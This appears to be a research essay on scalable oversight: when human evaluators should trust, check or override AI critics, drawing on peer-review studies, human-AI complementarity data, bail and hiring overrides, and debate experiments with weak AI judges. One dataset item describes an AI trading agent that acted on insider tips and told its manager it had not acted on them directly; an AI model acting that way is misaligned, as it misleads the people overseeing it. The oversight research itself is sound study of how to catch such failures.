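A partial test uses tasks that specialists can check but ordinary evaluators cannot. The developer trains the critic on ordinary evaluators' labels and compares its verdicts with the specialists' labels. If the critic is accurate where the ordinary evaluators are wrong, it has learned more than to imitate them. This is some reason to trust it on tasks slightly too hard for the specialists to check, but a weaker one the harder those tasks are.

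### Who supplies the reference label

Even on checkable tasks, the people or programs that supply the reference labels can be wrong. If the critic is right with probability a, the reference label is right with probability ρ, there are two possible verdicts and the errors are independent, the two agree with probability

aρ + (1 − a)(1 − ρ)

A critic that is right on 95% of cases scores only 86% against reference labels that are 90% accurate. A worse critic, right on 90% of cases, scores 100% if it makes exactly the same mistakes as the labels. Human reference labels can therefore understate the accuracy of a critic that is better than the humans, and labels from another AI system can overstate a critic's accuracy if the two systems make the same mistakes.

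Peer review, in which scholars comment on one another's papers before publication, has no obvious reference label, so King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, used the preferences of blinded judges. They took 124 papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before academics submit them to a journal. The papers came with 134 human reviews, and 88% of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated their review as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, then reviewed each paper twice, once with the instructions given to the human reviewers and once with a purpose-built prompt and web search.

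The main judge was another AI system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It preferred the AI review in all 132 comparisons that it decided, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). Times Higher Education reported that three former editors of leading journals also ranked ten randomly chosen pairs. They picked the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements (87%), according to Turner's *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (2026). If the 30 judgements were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 70% to 95%. It should be wider because the editors all ranked the same ten pairs. The editors' judgements therefore support a clear preference for the AI reviews, but they cover only a small part of the material.

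The political scientist Musgrave thinks King and Worthington claim too much. His criticisms draw partly on a review of their paper that he had Claude Opus 5.5 write. He objects that the judges did not see the papers, so they may have rewarded the form of a review over its scholarship. King and Worthington acknowledge that the judge made the overall ranking from the reviews alone. But they also checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts, and found that the AI made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate and cited no fabricated sources. This check comes closer to measuring accuracy than the rankings do. Musgrave also says they did not test whether the AI judge simply liked AI prose. But they rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, and Turner reports that the AI reviews kept their advantage.

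Musgrave's objection to the scoring criteria is harder to answer. The judges assessed the reviews by rapidPeer's criteria, and rapidPeer asks for comprehensive comments that help an author revise. Musgrave thinks the best human reviewers pick out the most important points, rather than listing every fault, and use them to help authors and editors decide where a field should go. Evidence from AAAI-26, an artificial intelligence conference, gives his objection some support. The conference added an AI review to the human reviews of 22,977 papers and surveyed the people involved. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that respondents preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy, but it lists difficulty in judging which problems matter most as one of the AI reviews' weaknesses.

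Other researchers have used planted errors as reference labels. GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report, describes a preprint in which a team led by Ruslan Rust gave language models medical papers containing such errors. The best model found 96% of the errors, while human reviewers in a 2008 study had found 27%. The labels are unusually reliable because the researchers knew where the errors were. The comparison between humans and models is less reliable, because nobody had asked the human reviewers to list every error, and many may have stopped once they found one serious enough to reject the paper.

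*How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) looks instead at which papers three leading finance journals published within two years of a conference. With this measure, nobody has to compare reviews, but publication depends on the decisions of editors and referees, so an AI reviewer that reproduced their prejudices would score well.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed individual criticisms of papers from the Nature family of journals and judged 81.8% of the points raised only by AI reviewers to be correct. AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for human reviewers. This overlap matters for King and Worthington's choice of judge. They used GPT-5.5 because it came from a different developer than the reviewer and so would share no lineage with it, but AI systems from different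 developers may still pick out and favor the same things. The editors' rankings and the check of claims against the manuscripts provide some protection against this.

An evaluator checking a draft for mistakes now has good reason to take such a review seriously. King and Worthington did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers. Turner adds that their results do not cover the decision to publish, which he thinks an accountable person should make because it is a judgement about what a field ought to read. King himself asked in Times Higher Education whether OpenAI and Anthropic should be deciding what good science is, a question that better error detection would not answer.

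### Facts and values

Many verdicts combine facts and values. An evaluator who judges a chatbot's advice about a strict diet has to decide whether the diet is dangerous and how far the chatbot should respect an adult's wish to try it anyway. If a critic has an excellent record on medical questions, she has a reason to defer to it about the danger, but it is less clear what record could justify deferring to it about how far to respect the adult's wish.

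Sophie Bridgers, Rishub Jain and their co-authors found in a fact-checking study that an AI rater was more accurate than individual humans, but they make an exception for human values. They argue that humans are by definition more accurate than any AI about these, because nothing can be a human value unless humans hold it. An AI system that contradicted what all humans valued would therefore be wrong.

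One objection is that raters often misreport their own values. They may be tired, short of time or paid by the item, and the wording of a question can change their answers. Bridgers, replying on the authors' behalf, accepts this. She distinguishes what people say under particular conditions, which can be inaccurate, from what they would endorse under the best conditions, which sets the standard. If no human would endorse an AI system's action even under the best conditions, the action is not in line with human values. She concedes that "accuracy" may mislead here and that it might have been better to call humans the source of information about their values.

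On this reading of the argument, humans are the source of the reference label, but any particular evaluator can still be inaccurate. Suppose an evaluator's quick choices match what she would say after careful thought 80% of the time, and a critic predicts her considered view correctly 90% of the time. The critic is then a better guide to her values than her quick choices are, and deferring to it would bring her labels closer to those values. But the 90% figure can only come from cases in which she, or someone in her position, did think carefully, so the developer would still need people to supply those considered judgements.

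The reader who had raised objections agreed that humans are the source of information about their values, but doubted that better conditions would make their answers reliable. He argued that people are inconsistent even in neutral settings, and that some may regard their snap judgements as an important part of who they are. He would rather have an AI system learn an account of human values that allows for this inconsistency. He also argued that if an AI system could accurately predict how a human committee would respond to a proposal, the committee would not need to meet. Bridgers replied that people would still need to give some input to establish that the predictions were accurate. She agreed that people could contribute less if the predictions were accurate, but said they would still need to contribute something, because values change and an AI system might behave differently once in use.

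Her reply seems right about verification, but it leaves open whose values the labels should record. Suppose 60% of evaluators prefer blunt answers and 40% prefer gentle ones, and the developer uses the majority view as the reference label. A critic that always chooses the blunt answer scores 100%. An evaluator who prefers gentle answers scores 0%, even though she reports her own preference perfectly. If everyone defers to the critic, the labels will show unanimous support for bluntness, and the developer will not learn that 40% of evaluators disagree. So when an evaluator is asked which answer she prefers, the critic's high score gives her no reason to change her label.

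### Deferring on moral questions

Some value questions are not about what people prefer. An evaluator may have to judge whether it was wrong for a chatbot to help a user deceive a relative, and she may think the question has a correct answer that most people could miss. If she is right, a critic could in principle be more reliable than she is.

Philosophers disagree about whether she should then defer. Sarah McGrath, in *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009), starts from the observation that it seems odd to believe that eating meat is wrong merely because someone else says so, although it is normal to accept facts about the physical world this way. In later work, McGrath points out that moral experts are hard to identify. Anyone can compare a forecaster's predictions with the weather, but there is no similar independent check on moral judgements. An evaluator who tests a critic on moral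 questions is in much the same position as Elga's Ann was with Beth. The evaluator usually has to rely on moral views she already holds, so a critic that often disagrees with her will seem unreliable even if it is right.

Alison Hills, in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), gives a different reason for reluctance to defer. She argues that moral knowledge is not enough, and that people should also aim to understand why an act is wrong, which includes being able to apply the reasons to new cases. Someone who merely accepts a verdict does not gain this ability. An evaluator who accepts a critic's verdict that the deception was wrong, without understanding why, is poorly placed to notice the mistake if the critic also condemns a surprise party.

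David Enoch, in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), replies that the claims of the people affected by a decision outweigh the decision maker's interest in working things out for herself. If a critic is less likely than the evaluator to approve something that wrongs others, the evaluator exposes them to greater risk by insisting on her own view. This seems a good argument when the critic is more reliable, and Enoch can accept that something of value is lost when the evaluator defers. But the argument requires evidence of the critic's reliability, and McGrath's difficulty is how to get that evidence.

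An evaluator's later judgements can provide some evidence that a critic is more accurate than she is. Suppose she records her verdicts on a set of hard cases and reconsiders them months later. If she repeatedly changes her verdict to the one the critic gave at the start, she has grounds to expect that she would eventually agree with it on the next case too. She must reach the later judgements without rereading the critic's arguments, or they would show only that the critic is persuasive.

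## What the evaluator adds when the two disagree

An evaluator who knows that the critic is more accurate than her may still improve on it, but only on outputs where their verdicts differ. If both would mark an output as flawed, the label is "flawed" whichever of them decides. Her agreement can make the developer more confident in that label but cannot change it. To find out what she contributes, the developer has to count how often each of them is right when they disagree.

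### The four possible outcomes

Suppose again that the evaluator is right on 75% of outputs and the critic on 90%. If their errors are independent, both are right on 67.5% of outputs, both are wrong on 2.5%, and they disagree on the remaining 30%. The correction opportunity is the 7.5% of outputs on which only the evaluator is right. The risk is the 22.5% on which only the critic is right, since using the evaluator's verdict there would replace a correct label with a wrong one. The correction rate is the evaluator's accuracy on the outputs the critic gets wrong, here 7.5/10 = 75%.

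A perfect chooser, who always picked the right verdict when at least one of the two had given it, would reach 90% + 7.5% = 97.5% accuracy. In general, a perfect chooser's gain over the better of two judges is the smaller of the opportunity and the risk.

Actual accuracy can fall short of this ceiling. Someone who judged every output by tossing a coin would be right on half of the critic's mistakes, a correction rate of 50%. Anyone who always knew whether to trust the coin or the critic could combine them to reach 95% accuracy. Nobody could gain those five extra points in practice, because there is no way to tell when the coin is right. Part of any human's correction opportunity may likewise be luck.

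### When an override pays

With two possible verdicts, every override either repairs a mistake or spoils a correct label. If the critic's accuracy is a, and the evaluator overrides it in a share u of all cases and is right in a share s of those overrides, the final accuracy is

a + us − u(1 − s) = a + u(2s − 1)

This is higher than a only if s is greater than one half, meaning that she is right in more than half of the overrides she makes. Disagreements in which she gives way do not count toward s. If she never gives way, u is 30% and s is 25%, and the formula returns her own accuracy of 75%.

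So the evaluator has to be selective about when she insists on her verdict. Over 1,000 outputs, she is right in 75 disagreements and wrong in 225. She gains only if her rate of insisting is more than three times as high in the first group as in the second. If she insists in 40 of the 75 and 10 of the 225, she corrects 40 labels and introduces 10 errors, which raises accuracy from 90% to 93%.

Suppose the critic is instead right on 99% of outputs, while the evaluator is unchanged. If their errors are still independent, they disagree on 255 outputs, and she is right about 7.5 of them. With the same ability to tell when her disagreements are correct, she corrects 4 labels and makes 11 correct ones wrong. Her overrides raised accuracy by three percentage points with the weaker critic, but now lower it by 0.7 points.

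When there are more than two possible answers, an override can also replace one wrong answer with another, so the evaluator needs more helpful overrides than harmful ones. The threshold of one half also assumes that all mistakes are equally bad. If accepting a flawed output is k times as bad as rejecting a sound one, vetoing outputs that the critic approved is worthwhile if she is right in more than 1/(1 + k) of those vetoes. For k = 5 the threshold is one in six, so the vetoes in the earlier example were worth making even though three out of four were wrong.

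When the two disagree, the evaluator needs some sign of when she is likely to be the one who is right. It could be her own knowledge of the subject or low confidence on the AI's part. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, the AI did significantly worse than human raters on the sentences where it was less confident.

### When both make the same mistakes

Two judges who read the same text may well fall for the same things. A confident tone or a plausible invented reference can mislead a person and an AI system alike. Let h be the evaluator's accuracy, and let C be the share of cases on which both are wrong, minus the share one would expect if their errors were independent:

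C = P(both wrong) − (1 − h)(1 − a)

Then

opportunity = h(1 − a) − C

risk = a(1 − h) − C

Each additional case that both get wrong reduces the opportunity by one case and the risk by one case. In the table, again for 1,000 outputs, the accuracies stay at 75% and 90% and only the number of shared errors changes.

| | No overlap | Independent | Correlated | Complete overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
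| Both right | 650 | 675 | 725 | 750 |
| Only the evaluator right | 100 | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| Only the critic right | 250 | 225 | 175 | 150 |
| Both wrong | 0 | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Correction rate | 100% | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Best possible accuracy | 100% | 97.5% | 92.5% | 90% |
| Error correlation | −0.19 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

The error correlation in the last row is C divided by the square root of h(1 − h)a(1 − a). It would reach 1 only if the two judges were wrong on exactly the same cases, which is impossible when one makes more mistakes than the other. The maximum for this pair is 0.58, and an evaluator whose errors are that correlated with the critic's never corrects the critic.

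The rate of agreement rises from 65% in the first column to 85% in the last, so a developer who took high agreement as a sign that evaluation was going well would prefer the evaluator who contributes least. Agreement is also weaker evidence when errors are correlated. A verdict that both judges give is right 96.4% of the time with independent errors, but 90.6% of the time (725/800) in the correlated column, which is hardly better than the critic alone. When the two disagree, the odds that the critic is right are 7 to 1 in the correlated column, compared with 3 to 1 under independence.

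### Human committees and AI models on 3,957 items

The overlap between real human and AI errors has to be measured. The largest attempt so far on tasks related to AI safety is *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), which is also the source of the definitions of opportunity and risk used above. It reports 35,613 judgements from 416 paid raters on 3,957 items in eight datasets. The raters decided, among other things, whether an AI assistant's last message was deceptive, whether a household robot should carry out or refuse a task, and which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. Three people answered each item without help, and their most common answer counted as the human committee's verdict. Two AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, answered the same questions.

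The committees were right on 62.5% of items and Sonnet on 65.3%. Only the committees were right on 12.7% of items, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%. Choosing correctly every time they disagreed would therefore have raised accuracy to 78.0%. With Gemini, only the committees were right on 13.2% of items and only Gemini on 14.2%, and the highest possible accuracy was 76.6%.

If the committees' and Sonnet's errors had been independent, the opportunity would have been 0.625 × 0.347, or 21.7%. Shared mistakes reduced it to 12.7%.

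The two AI models overlapped more with each other than with people. On the held-out test items, the correlation was 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini and 0.41 between humans and a model. Pairing a model with the human committee gave a ceiling of 78.1% to 79.1%, compared with 74.9% for pairing the two models. The committees were less accurate than Gemini overall, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), which tested people and four AI models on spotting synthetic legal evidence, reports a wider gap. Across 999 images, the correlation was 0.66 to 0.84 for pairs of models and 0.26 to 0.34 for humans and any one model. A developer who replaces the evaluator with another AI system may therefore get a more accurate second judge that catches fewer of the critic's mistakes.

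Some of the human advantage fell into recognisable groups, so it is less likely to be due to luck. Among robot tasks with clearly specified objects and actions, the committees correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that they accepted. On safe tasks, Sonnet was right in 15 disagreements and the committees in one. The committees therefore refused more often overall, but most of their extra refusals were correct. In reports from an AI agent that had received insider tips about shares, Sonnet saw deception in 31 honest messages that the committees judged correctly, and the committees made the opposite mistake only twice. Shi and colleagues found these groups by looking through the disagreements afterwards, so a developer should check them on new items before relying on them. Their automatic methods for deciding when to use the human's answer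 did slightly worse on average than simply using the better of the two judges.

The size of the opportunity depends on how the tasks were chosen. The aim was to find datasets on which an AI model scored below 70%, and several were rejected because AI was already close to perfect on them, including one on hidden back doors in code where it scored 95.8%. The opportunity can never exceed the critic's error rate, so it could not be 12.7% with a critic that is right on 90% of cases. The finding that people and models err differently might still hold for much more accurate critics, but that can't be assumed.

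### What assistance did to the corrections

Other raters answered the same items with AI help. In one version, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. Both models gave raters proposed answers and reasons before the raters decided, though neither acted purely as a critic.

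| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| *Candidate answers, compared with Sonnet* | | |
| Committee accuracy, all items | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Committee accuracy where Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| *Smaller questions, compared with Gemini* | | |
| Committee accuracy, all items | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Committee accuracy where Gemini was wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Total accuracy barely moved because the committees improved on the items the model got right, where they had little to add. Their accuracy on those items rose by 7.3 points with candidate answers and 11.5 with smaller questions. The correction opportunity fell from 12.7% to about 7.1% for Sonnet and from 13.2% to about 8.0% for Gemini, and the ceilings fell with it. A developer who looked only at the raters' overall accuracy would have concluded that one form of help was nearly harmless and the other somewhat useful.

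Some of the lost corrections were important. On detailed plans for unsafe robot tasks, committee accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with smaller questions, though it rose on safe plans. Offering alternatives also helped little. Raters who picked from the list could not see which candidate Sonnet favoured, yet when that candidate was wrong and another was correct, they chose the correct one only 11% of the time in the deception task and 16% in the task about chatbot replies.

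Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons are observational. They ran the conditions as separate studies in July and August 2026, and their records do not establish that participants were randomly assigned, so the assisted raters may already have differed from the others. A simple difference in ability would not explain the results well, since weaker raters should do worse on both groups of items, and the assisted raters did better on one and worse on the other. Still, only 11 people supplied the unassisted judgements on the robot tasks, and the confidence intervals for the committees account for random variation in the choice of questions but not in the choice of raters.

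An item counted as one the AI got wrong if the model's separate answer to it was wrong, regardless of what the rater saw on the screen. On two datasets, the models could search the web when answering on their own but not when assisting raters. The drop therefore shows that assisted raters shared more of the model's errors, which is close to over-reliance but not quite the same.

People who form a view before they see the AI's answer may have the opposite problem of deferring too little. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) analyses ten datasets in which the human's first choice and the AI's differed in about 33% of cases. The AI was right and the human wrong in 21% of all cases, but people switched to the AI's answer in only 34% of those, so they kept a wrong answer in about 14% of all cases. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos and could revise their ratings in response to an AI judge.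 They agreed clearly less with planted errors than with correct AI outputs, yet they revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. Keeping their own rating often preserves a correction when the AI is wrong, but it also preserves the evaluators' own mistakes.

### Several evaluators and one critic

Developers often collect several judgements on the same output, hoping individual mistakes will cancel out. Suppose three evaluators, each right 75% of the time, judge independently of the critic and of each other. If the developer follows the critic except when all three contradict it, 92.8% of the labels are correct.

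If each of the three evaluators instead reads the critic's verdict first, adopts it in a randomly chosen 80% of cases, and judges for herself in the rest, her accuracy rises from 75% to 87%. But when the critic is wrong, each evaluator is right only 15% of the time, and all three are right in about one in 300 such cases. The same rule now gives 90.0% correct labels, no better than the critic alone.

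Statisticians express this loss as an effective number of votes. If the correctness of any two voters has correlation ρ, the average of n votes is about as informative as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For the three evaluators who read the critic first, ρ is about 0.51, so they count as one and a half. Adding more of them helps very little, since the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is just under two.

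Shi and colleagues' data show signs of this. On 240 questions that required a web search, individual raters were right 71.2% of the time without help and 71.0% with the smaller questions. Committees of three reached 80.4% without help but only 76.7% with the smaller questions. On the test of cultural knowledge, individual accuracy rose from 60.2% without help to 66.9% with candidate answers and 68.9% with smaller questions, while committee accuracy hardly changed, at 71.0%, 71.6% and 72.8% in the same three conditions. Committees could already achieve most of the individuals' gain by voting. The pattern did not appear on the reasoning puzzles, where voting helped raters with the smaller questions slightly more than it helped those without.

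In one item, an AI trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips and told its manager about the tips, but added that it had not acted on them directly. The reference label was "not deceptive" because the message disclosed the tips, though this is debatable. All three unassisted raters agreed with the label, while all three who saw Sonnet's candidate answers called the message deceptive, as did both AI models. The assisted raters were less confident than the unassisted ones. If a developer's database left out those confidence ratings, the assisted raters' votes would look like three people independently reaching the same conclusion.

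A developer can keep the votes separate by hiding the critic's verdict from some evaluators. *Beyond AI advice* describes a procedure in which a person and an AI judge a case separately, and a second person decides the case when they disagree. This procedure was more accurate than showing the AI's advice to one person. The gain came from accepting more of the AI's correct answers, since the second person was no better at rejecting its wrong ones.

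### Overrides by judges and managers

Courts and employers have longer experience with people overruling a more accurate system. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large American city. An algorithm estimated each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being rearrested before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release, 54% of its recommendations to detain, and 18% overall.

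A judge may override the algorithm because she thinks it has misjudged a defendant, or because she agrees about the risk but is willing to release more people. To separate these reasons, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge ranked defendants by risk as the algorithm did and differed only in wanting to release more of them, the misconduct rate among released defendants would be the same for both.

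The researchers also had to deal with missing outcomes, since nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. Because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, they could look at judges who released nearly everyone below a given risk score and extrapolate from those defendants' behavior to how all defendants below that score would have behaved if released.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar-looking defendants. The difference in their performance seems to have come from how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight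 to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

An override rate is therefore a poor measure of an evaluator's contribution. Her record of right and wrong overrides would be a better one, but it takes many cases to establish. The judges in this study averaged about 600 cases and 110 overrides each, and the estimates were still generally too imprecise to identify which individual judges were good.

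Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, found a similar result at 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service jobs. A test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could hire against it, such as by taking a yellow applicant when a green one was available. They made such exceptions in 22% of the cases where they could. Managers with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time, even when the researchers compared managers at the same location with similar applicants.

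Such managers might have faced unusually weak green applicants. To check this, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over and who started work later. Green applicants passed over for a red one stayed about 14% longer than the person hired first. Those passed over for a yellow one stayed about 4% longer, but that estimate is too noisy to rely on much. The exceptions did not bring in measurably more productive workers either. The main weakness is that the data do not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would seem to have overruled the test.

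Whether people override a recommendation also depends on the consequences they face for doing so. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30% to 40%, which is consistent with the recommendation making leniency less risky for the judge. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that, just before the vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, with little change in misconduct. An evaluator whose employer questions every override but never questions agreement has a similar reason to agree with the critic, whatever she believes about the output.

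The 90% figure should not be applied to people who evaluate AI outputs. Bail judges and hiring managers were predicting what someone would do months later and could not check their predictions at the time, whereas an evaluator can often run the program or look up the source. The bail algorithm and the hiring test also gave ratings without explanations, while a critic may give a persuasive explanation for a wrong verdict. However, a judge may know things about a defendant that the algorithm was not given, and the best judges seem to have owed their advantage to such knowledge. An evaluator who reads the same text as the critic has less extra knowledge of this kind, unless she brings her own experience or finds information the critic was not given.

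## Critiques taken on trust and critiques that are checked

A critique can give the evaluator information she did not have, even if she and the critic read the same text. Suppose a critic writes that a program crashes when a user enters a negative number. The evaluator might never have thought to try one, but now she can. If the program crashes, she knows it is flawed and no longer has to take the critic's word for it.

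### Testimony and claims to test

An evaluator who takes a critique as testimony believes it because of who gave it. Most people treat a doctor's reading of an X-ray this way, since they could not read the X-ray themselves. An evaluator can also treat a critique as a claim and test it, for instance by running the program or looking up a quotation.

Suppose the critic's claims about particular inputs are right 90% of the time. If the evaluator accepts the claim about negative numbers as testimony, she should be 90% confident in it. If she then learns that such claims are right only 60% of the time, her confidence should drop to 60%. Now suppose she runs the program herself and misreads the result 1% of the time. Seeing a crash multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.99/0.01 = 99. The odds rise from 9 to 1 to 891 to 1 if the critic is right 90% of the time, and from 1.5 to 1 to about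 149 to 1 if it is right 60% of the time. She should be more than 99% confident in both cases, so the critic's reliability now barely affects her confidence.

A weaker judge can reach the right answer this way for reasons she has checked herself. The critic may have searched thousands of inputs to find the negative number, which she could not have done, but she only has to run the program on that one. If the program does not crash, the odds fall from 9 to 1 in favour of the critic's claim to 11 to 1 against it, so she has good grounds for rejecting it. She still can't conclude that the program is sound, because it may fail on another input or have a flaw that the critic recognised but could not describe.

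A critic's approval of a program gives the evaluator very little to test, because one crash can show that a program is flawed but no single run can show that it is sound. In the example with 1,000 outputs, half of them flawed, a critic that is right 90% of the time wrongly flags 50 sound outputs and approves 50 flawed ones. If every flag came with an input said to make the program fail, an evaluator who ran them all could reject the 50 false alarms and raise accuracy to 95%, but she would still have to find the other 50 flaws herself.

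### When no claim is small enough to check

Many critiques depend on a judgment that the evaluator cannot check by running code or looking something up. A critic may object that a proposed experiment is unlikely to work because earlier results do not apply to the new setting. The evaluator can look up those results and confirm that the critic reports them correctly. But to judge whether they apply, she would have to know the field about as well as the critic does, or run the experiment.

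Breaking the objection into smaller steps doesn't always help. If an argument has 20 steps and she judges each one correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, she gets all 20 right only 36% of the time. Some arguments are also persuasive but too intricate for a judge to evaluate. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

In such cases she again has to take the critic's word, so her confidence in the objection can be no better founded than her evidence about the critic. She also has little basis for overriding it. The critic's record on claims she can test is only weak evidence here, because a critic that always quotes its sources correctly may still be a poor judge of experiments.

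### AI judges with a stronger critic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested when a critic helps a less capable judge. The judges were AI models, so the results apply to human evaluators only by analogy. A strong model, the proposer, first solved a problem. A second copy of that model, the critic, could agree or disagree with the solution, and the two then argued their positions. The weaker model read the solution and the exchange and decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the proposer defended its solution with no critic present.

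The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles that involve finding the pattern in coloured grids. Automatic tests or a hidden target grid supplied the reference labels. The judge could always see the whole problem and the proposed solution, so the critic had no evidence that the judge couldn't see.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1 because a judge who hears only the proposer tends to agree with it. For each of the two verdicts, let P be the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that are right, and R the share of the solutions deserving that verdict that receive it. Then

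F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

and macro-F1 is the average over the two verdicts. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.38, because it never identifies a wrong solution.

The table gives the results for the five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge. The verification columns show how often the judge did some checking of its own when its verdict was right. They come from *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's online account of the same experiments.

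| Strong model / judge | Task | Verification without critic | Verification with critic | Change in macro-F1, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 99% | 98% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 88% | 91% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 100% | 100% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 82% | 31% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 67% | 53% | −0.2 |

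The two small changes at the bottom are statistically indistinguishable from zero. In those pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked less once it had a critique to read. In the other three, the critic was better at this than the judge, and the judge kept checking. Every strong model in the experiment was better at judging solutions than at finding them, including the two whose criticism did not help. Recursive reward modelling assumes that evaluating a solution is easier than producing one, but here that was not enough to make criticism useful.

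Because both conditions failed in the same two pairings, the experiment cannot show which matters more. The successful pairings were also the most capable, and Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to distinguish their explanation from a general effect of capability.

The gains in the three successful pairings came mostly from the judge approving fewer wrong solutions. With the critic, the share it approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions it rejected stayed about the same. This is what one would expect if the judge was testing the critic's objections, since it would then accept the true ones and reject many of the false ones.

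The size of the gains depends on the judge's instructions and on the measure. With a simpler prompt, the 14-point gain on code shrank to 7.3 points. A commenter objected that macro-F1 can favour a judge whose verdicts are more evenly balanced, even if it is only guessing. In reply, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's June 2026 rewrite of *When does debate help a weak judge?* reported accuracy gains of 7.6, 10.8 and 10.9 points for the same three pairings. These gains are smaller but still substantial.

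The rewrite adds mathematics problems and reports gains over consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and task. In one of the new gains, on mathematics, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.682 after the proposer's defence alone and 0.746 after a debate, but 0.750 when it saw only the problem and the solution. The critic mainly undid the harm done by the one-sided defence. In the three original successes, however, debate beat judging without arguments by 15 to 19 points.

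### One objection checked and one dismissed

In one of the successful cases, the programming task was to take two numbers, n and s, and build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. A tree is a diagram that branches from a single root, and a node's subtree consists of that node and everything below it. The root's subtree contains all n nodes, and each of the other n − 1 subtrees contains at least one node, so the sum cannot be less than 2n − 1. The proposer's program rejected only values of s below n.

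Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample inputs and a trivial edge case, drew up a table of checks and approved the program, but it had not tried any input that could expose the mistake. The critic pointed out the lower bound and gave a case in which the program failed. The judge then derived the bound for itself and worked through n = 3 and s = 3. The smallest possible sum for three nodes is 5, so no such tree exists, but the program would accept the request. The judge changed its verdict to "incorrect". This took only a short derivation and one small example, both much easier than the original task.

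The failure involved a gpt-oss pairing. The proposer's program was right for every n from 1 upwards but wrong for n = 0, and the critic pointed this out. The judge again drew up a table of checks, but its row for n = 0 relied on a special case that the code did not contain. The program skipped its loop when n was 0 and printed 4. The judge rejected the objection with high confidence.

Elasky and colleagues describe this as treating the critique as testimony, although the judge did not defer to the critic. It weighed the critic's account against the proposer's and sided with the proposer, when running through a few lines of code would have settled the matter. A judge that does not check can therefore go wrong by dismissing a critic as well as by following one. Both wrong verdicts came with tables of checks that looked like verification, so anyone auditing such judgements would have to compare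 the entries with the program itself.

A judge can also verify an objection that does not settle the question. In pilot debates about mathematics, Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached the correct final answer through steps that made no sense. A critic could point out such a step and the judge could confirm the error, but this did not show that the final answer was wrong. A useful objection has to be small enough to check, and its truth has to matter to the verdict. An input that makes a program fail meets both requirements, which may be why code suits this method so well.

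### How much of the gain was deference

A judge that merely copied a better critic would also score higher than it did alone. To see how much copying occurred, Elasky and colleagues compared the judges' recall (the share of cases of a given kind that a judge classifies correctly) when the critic was right with their recall when it was wrong. For the larger Qwen pairing, recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. They conclude that much of the improvement probably comes from the critic's better classification, and that the judge is "likely just rubber stamping", although it was instructed to verify the solution itself.

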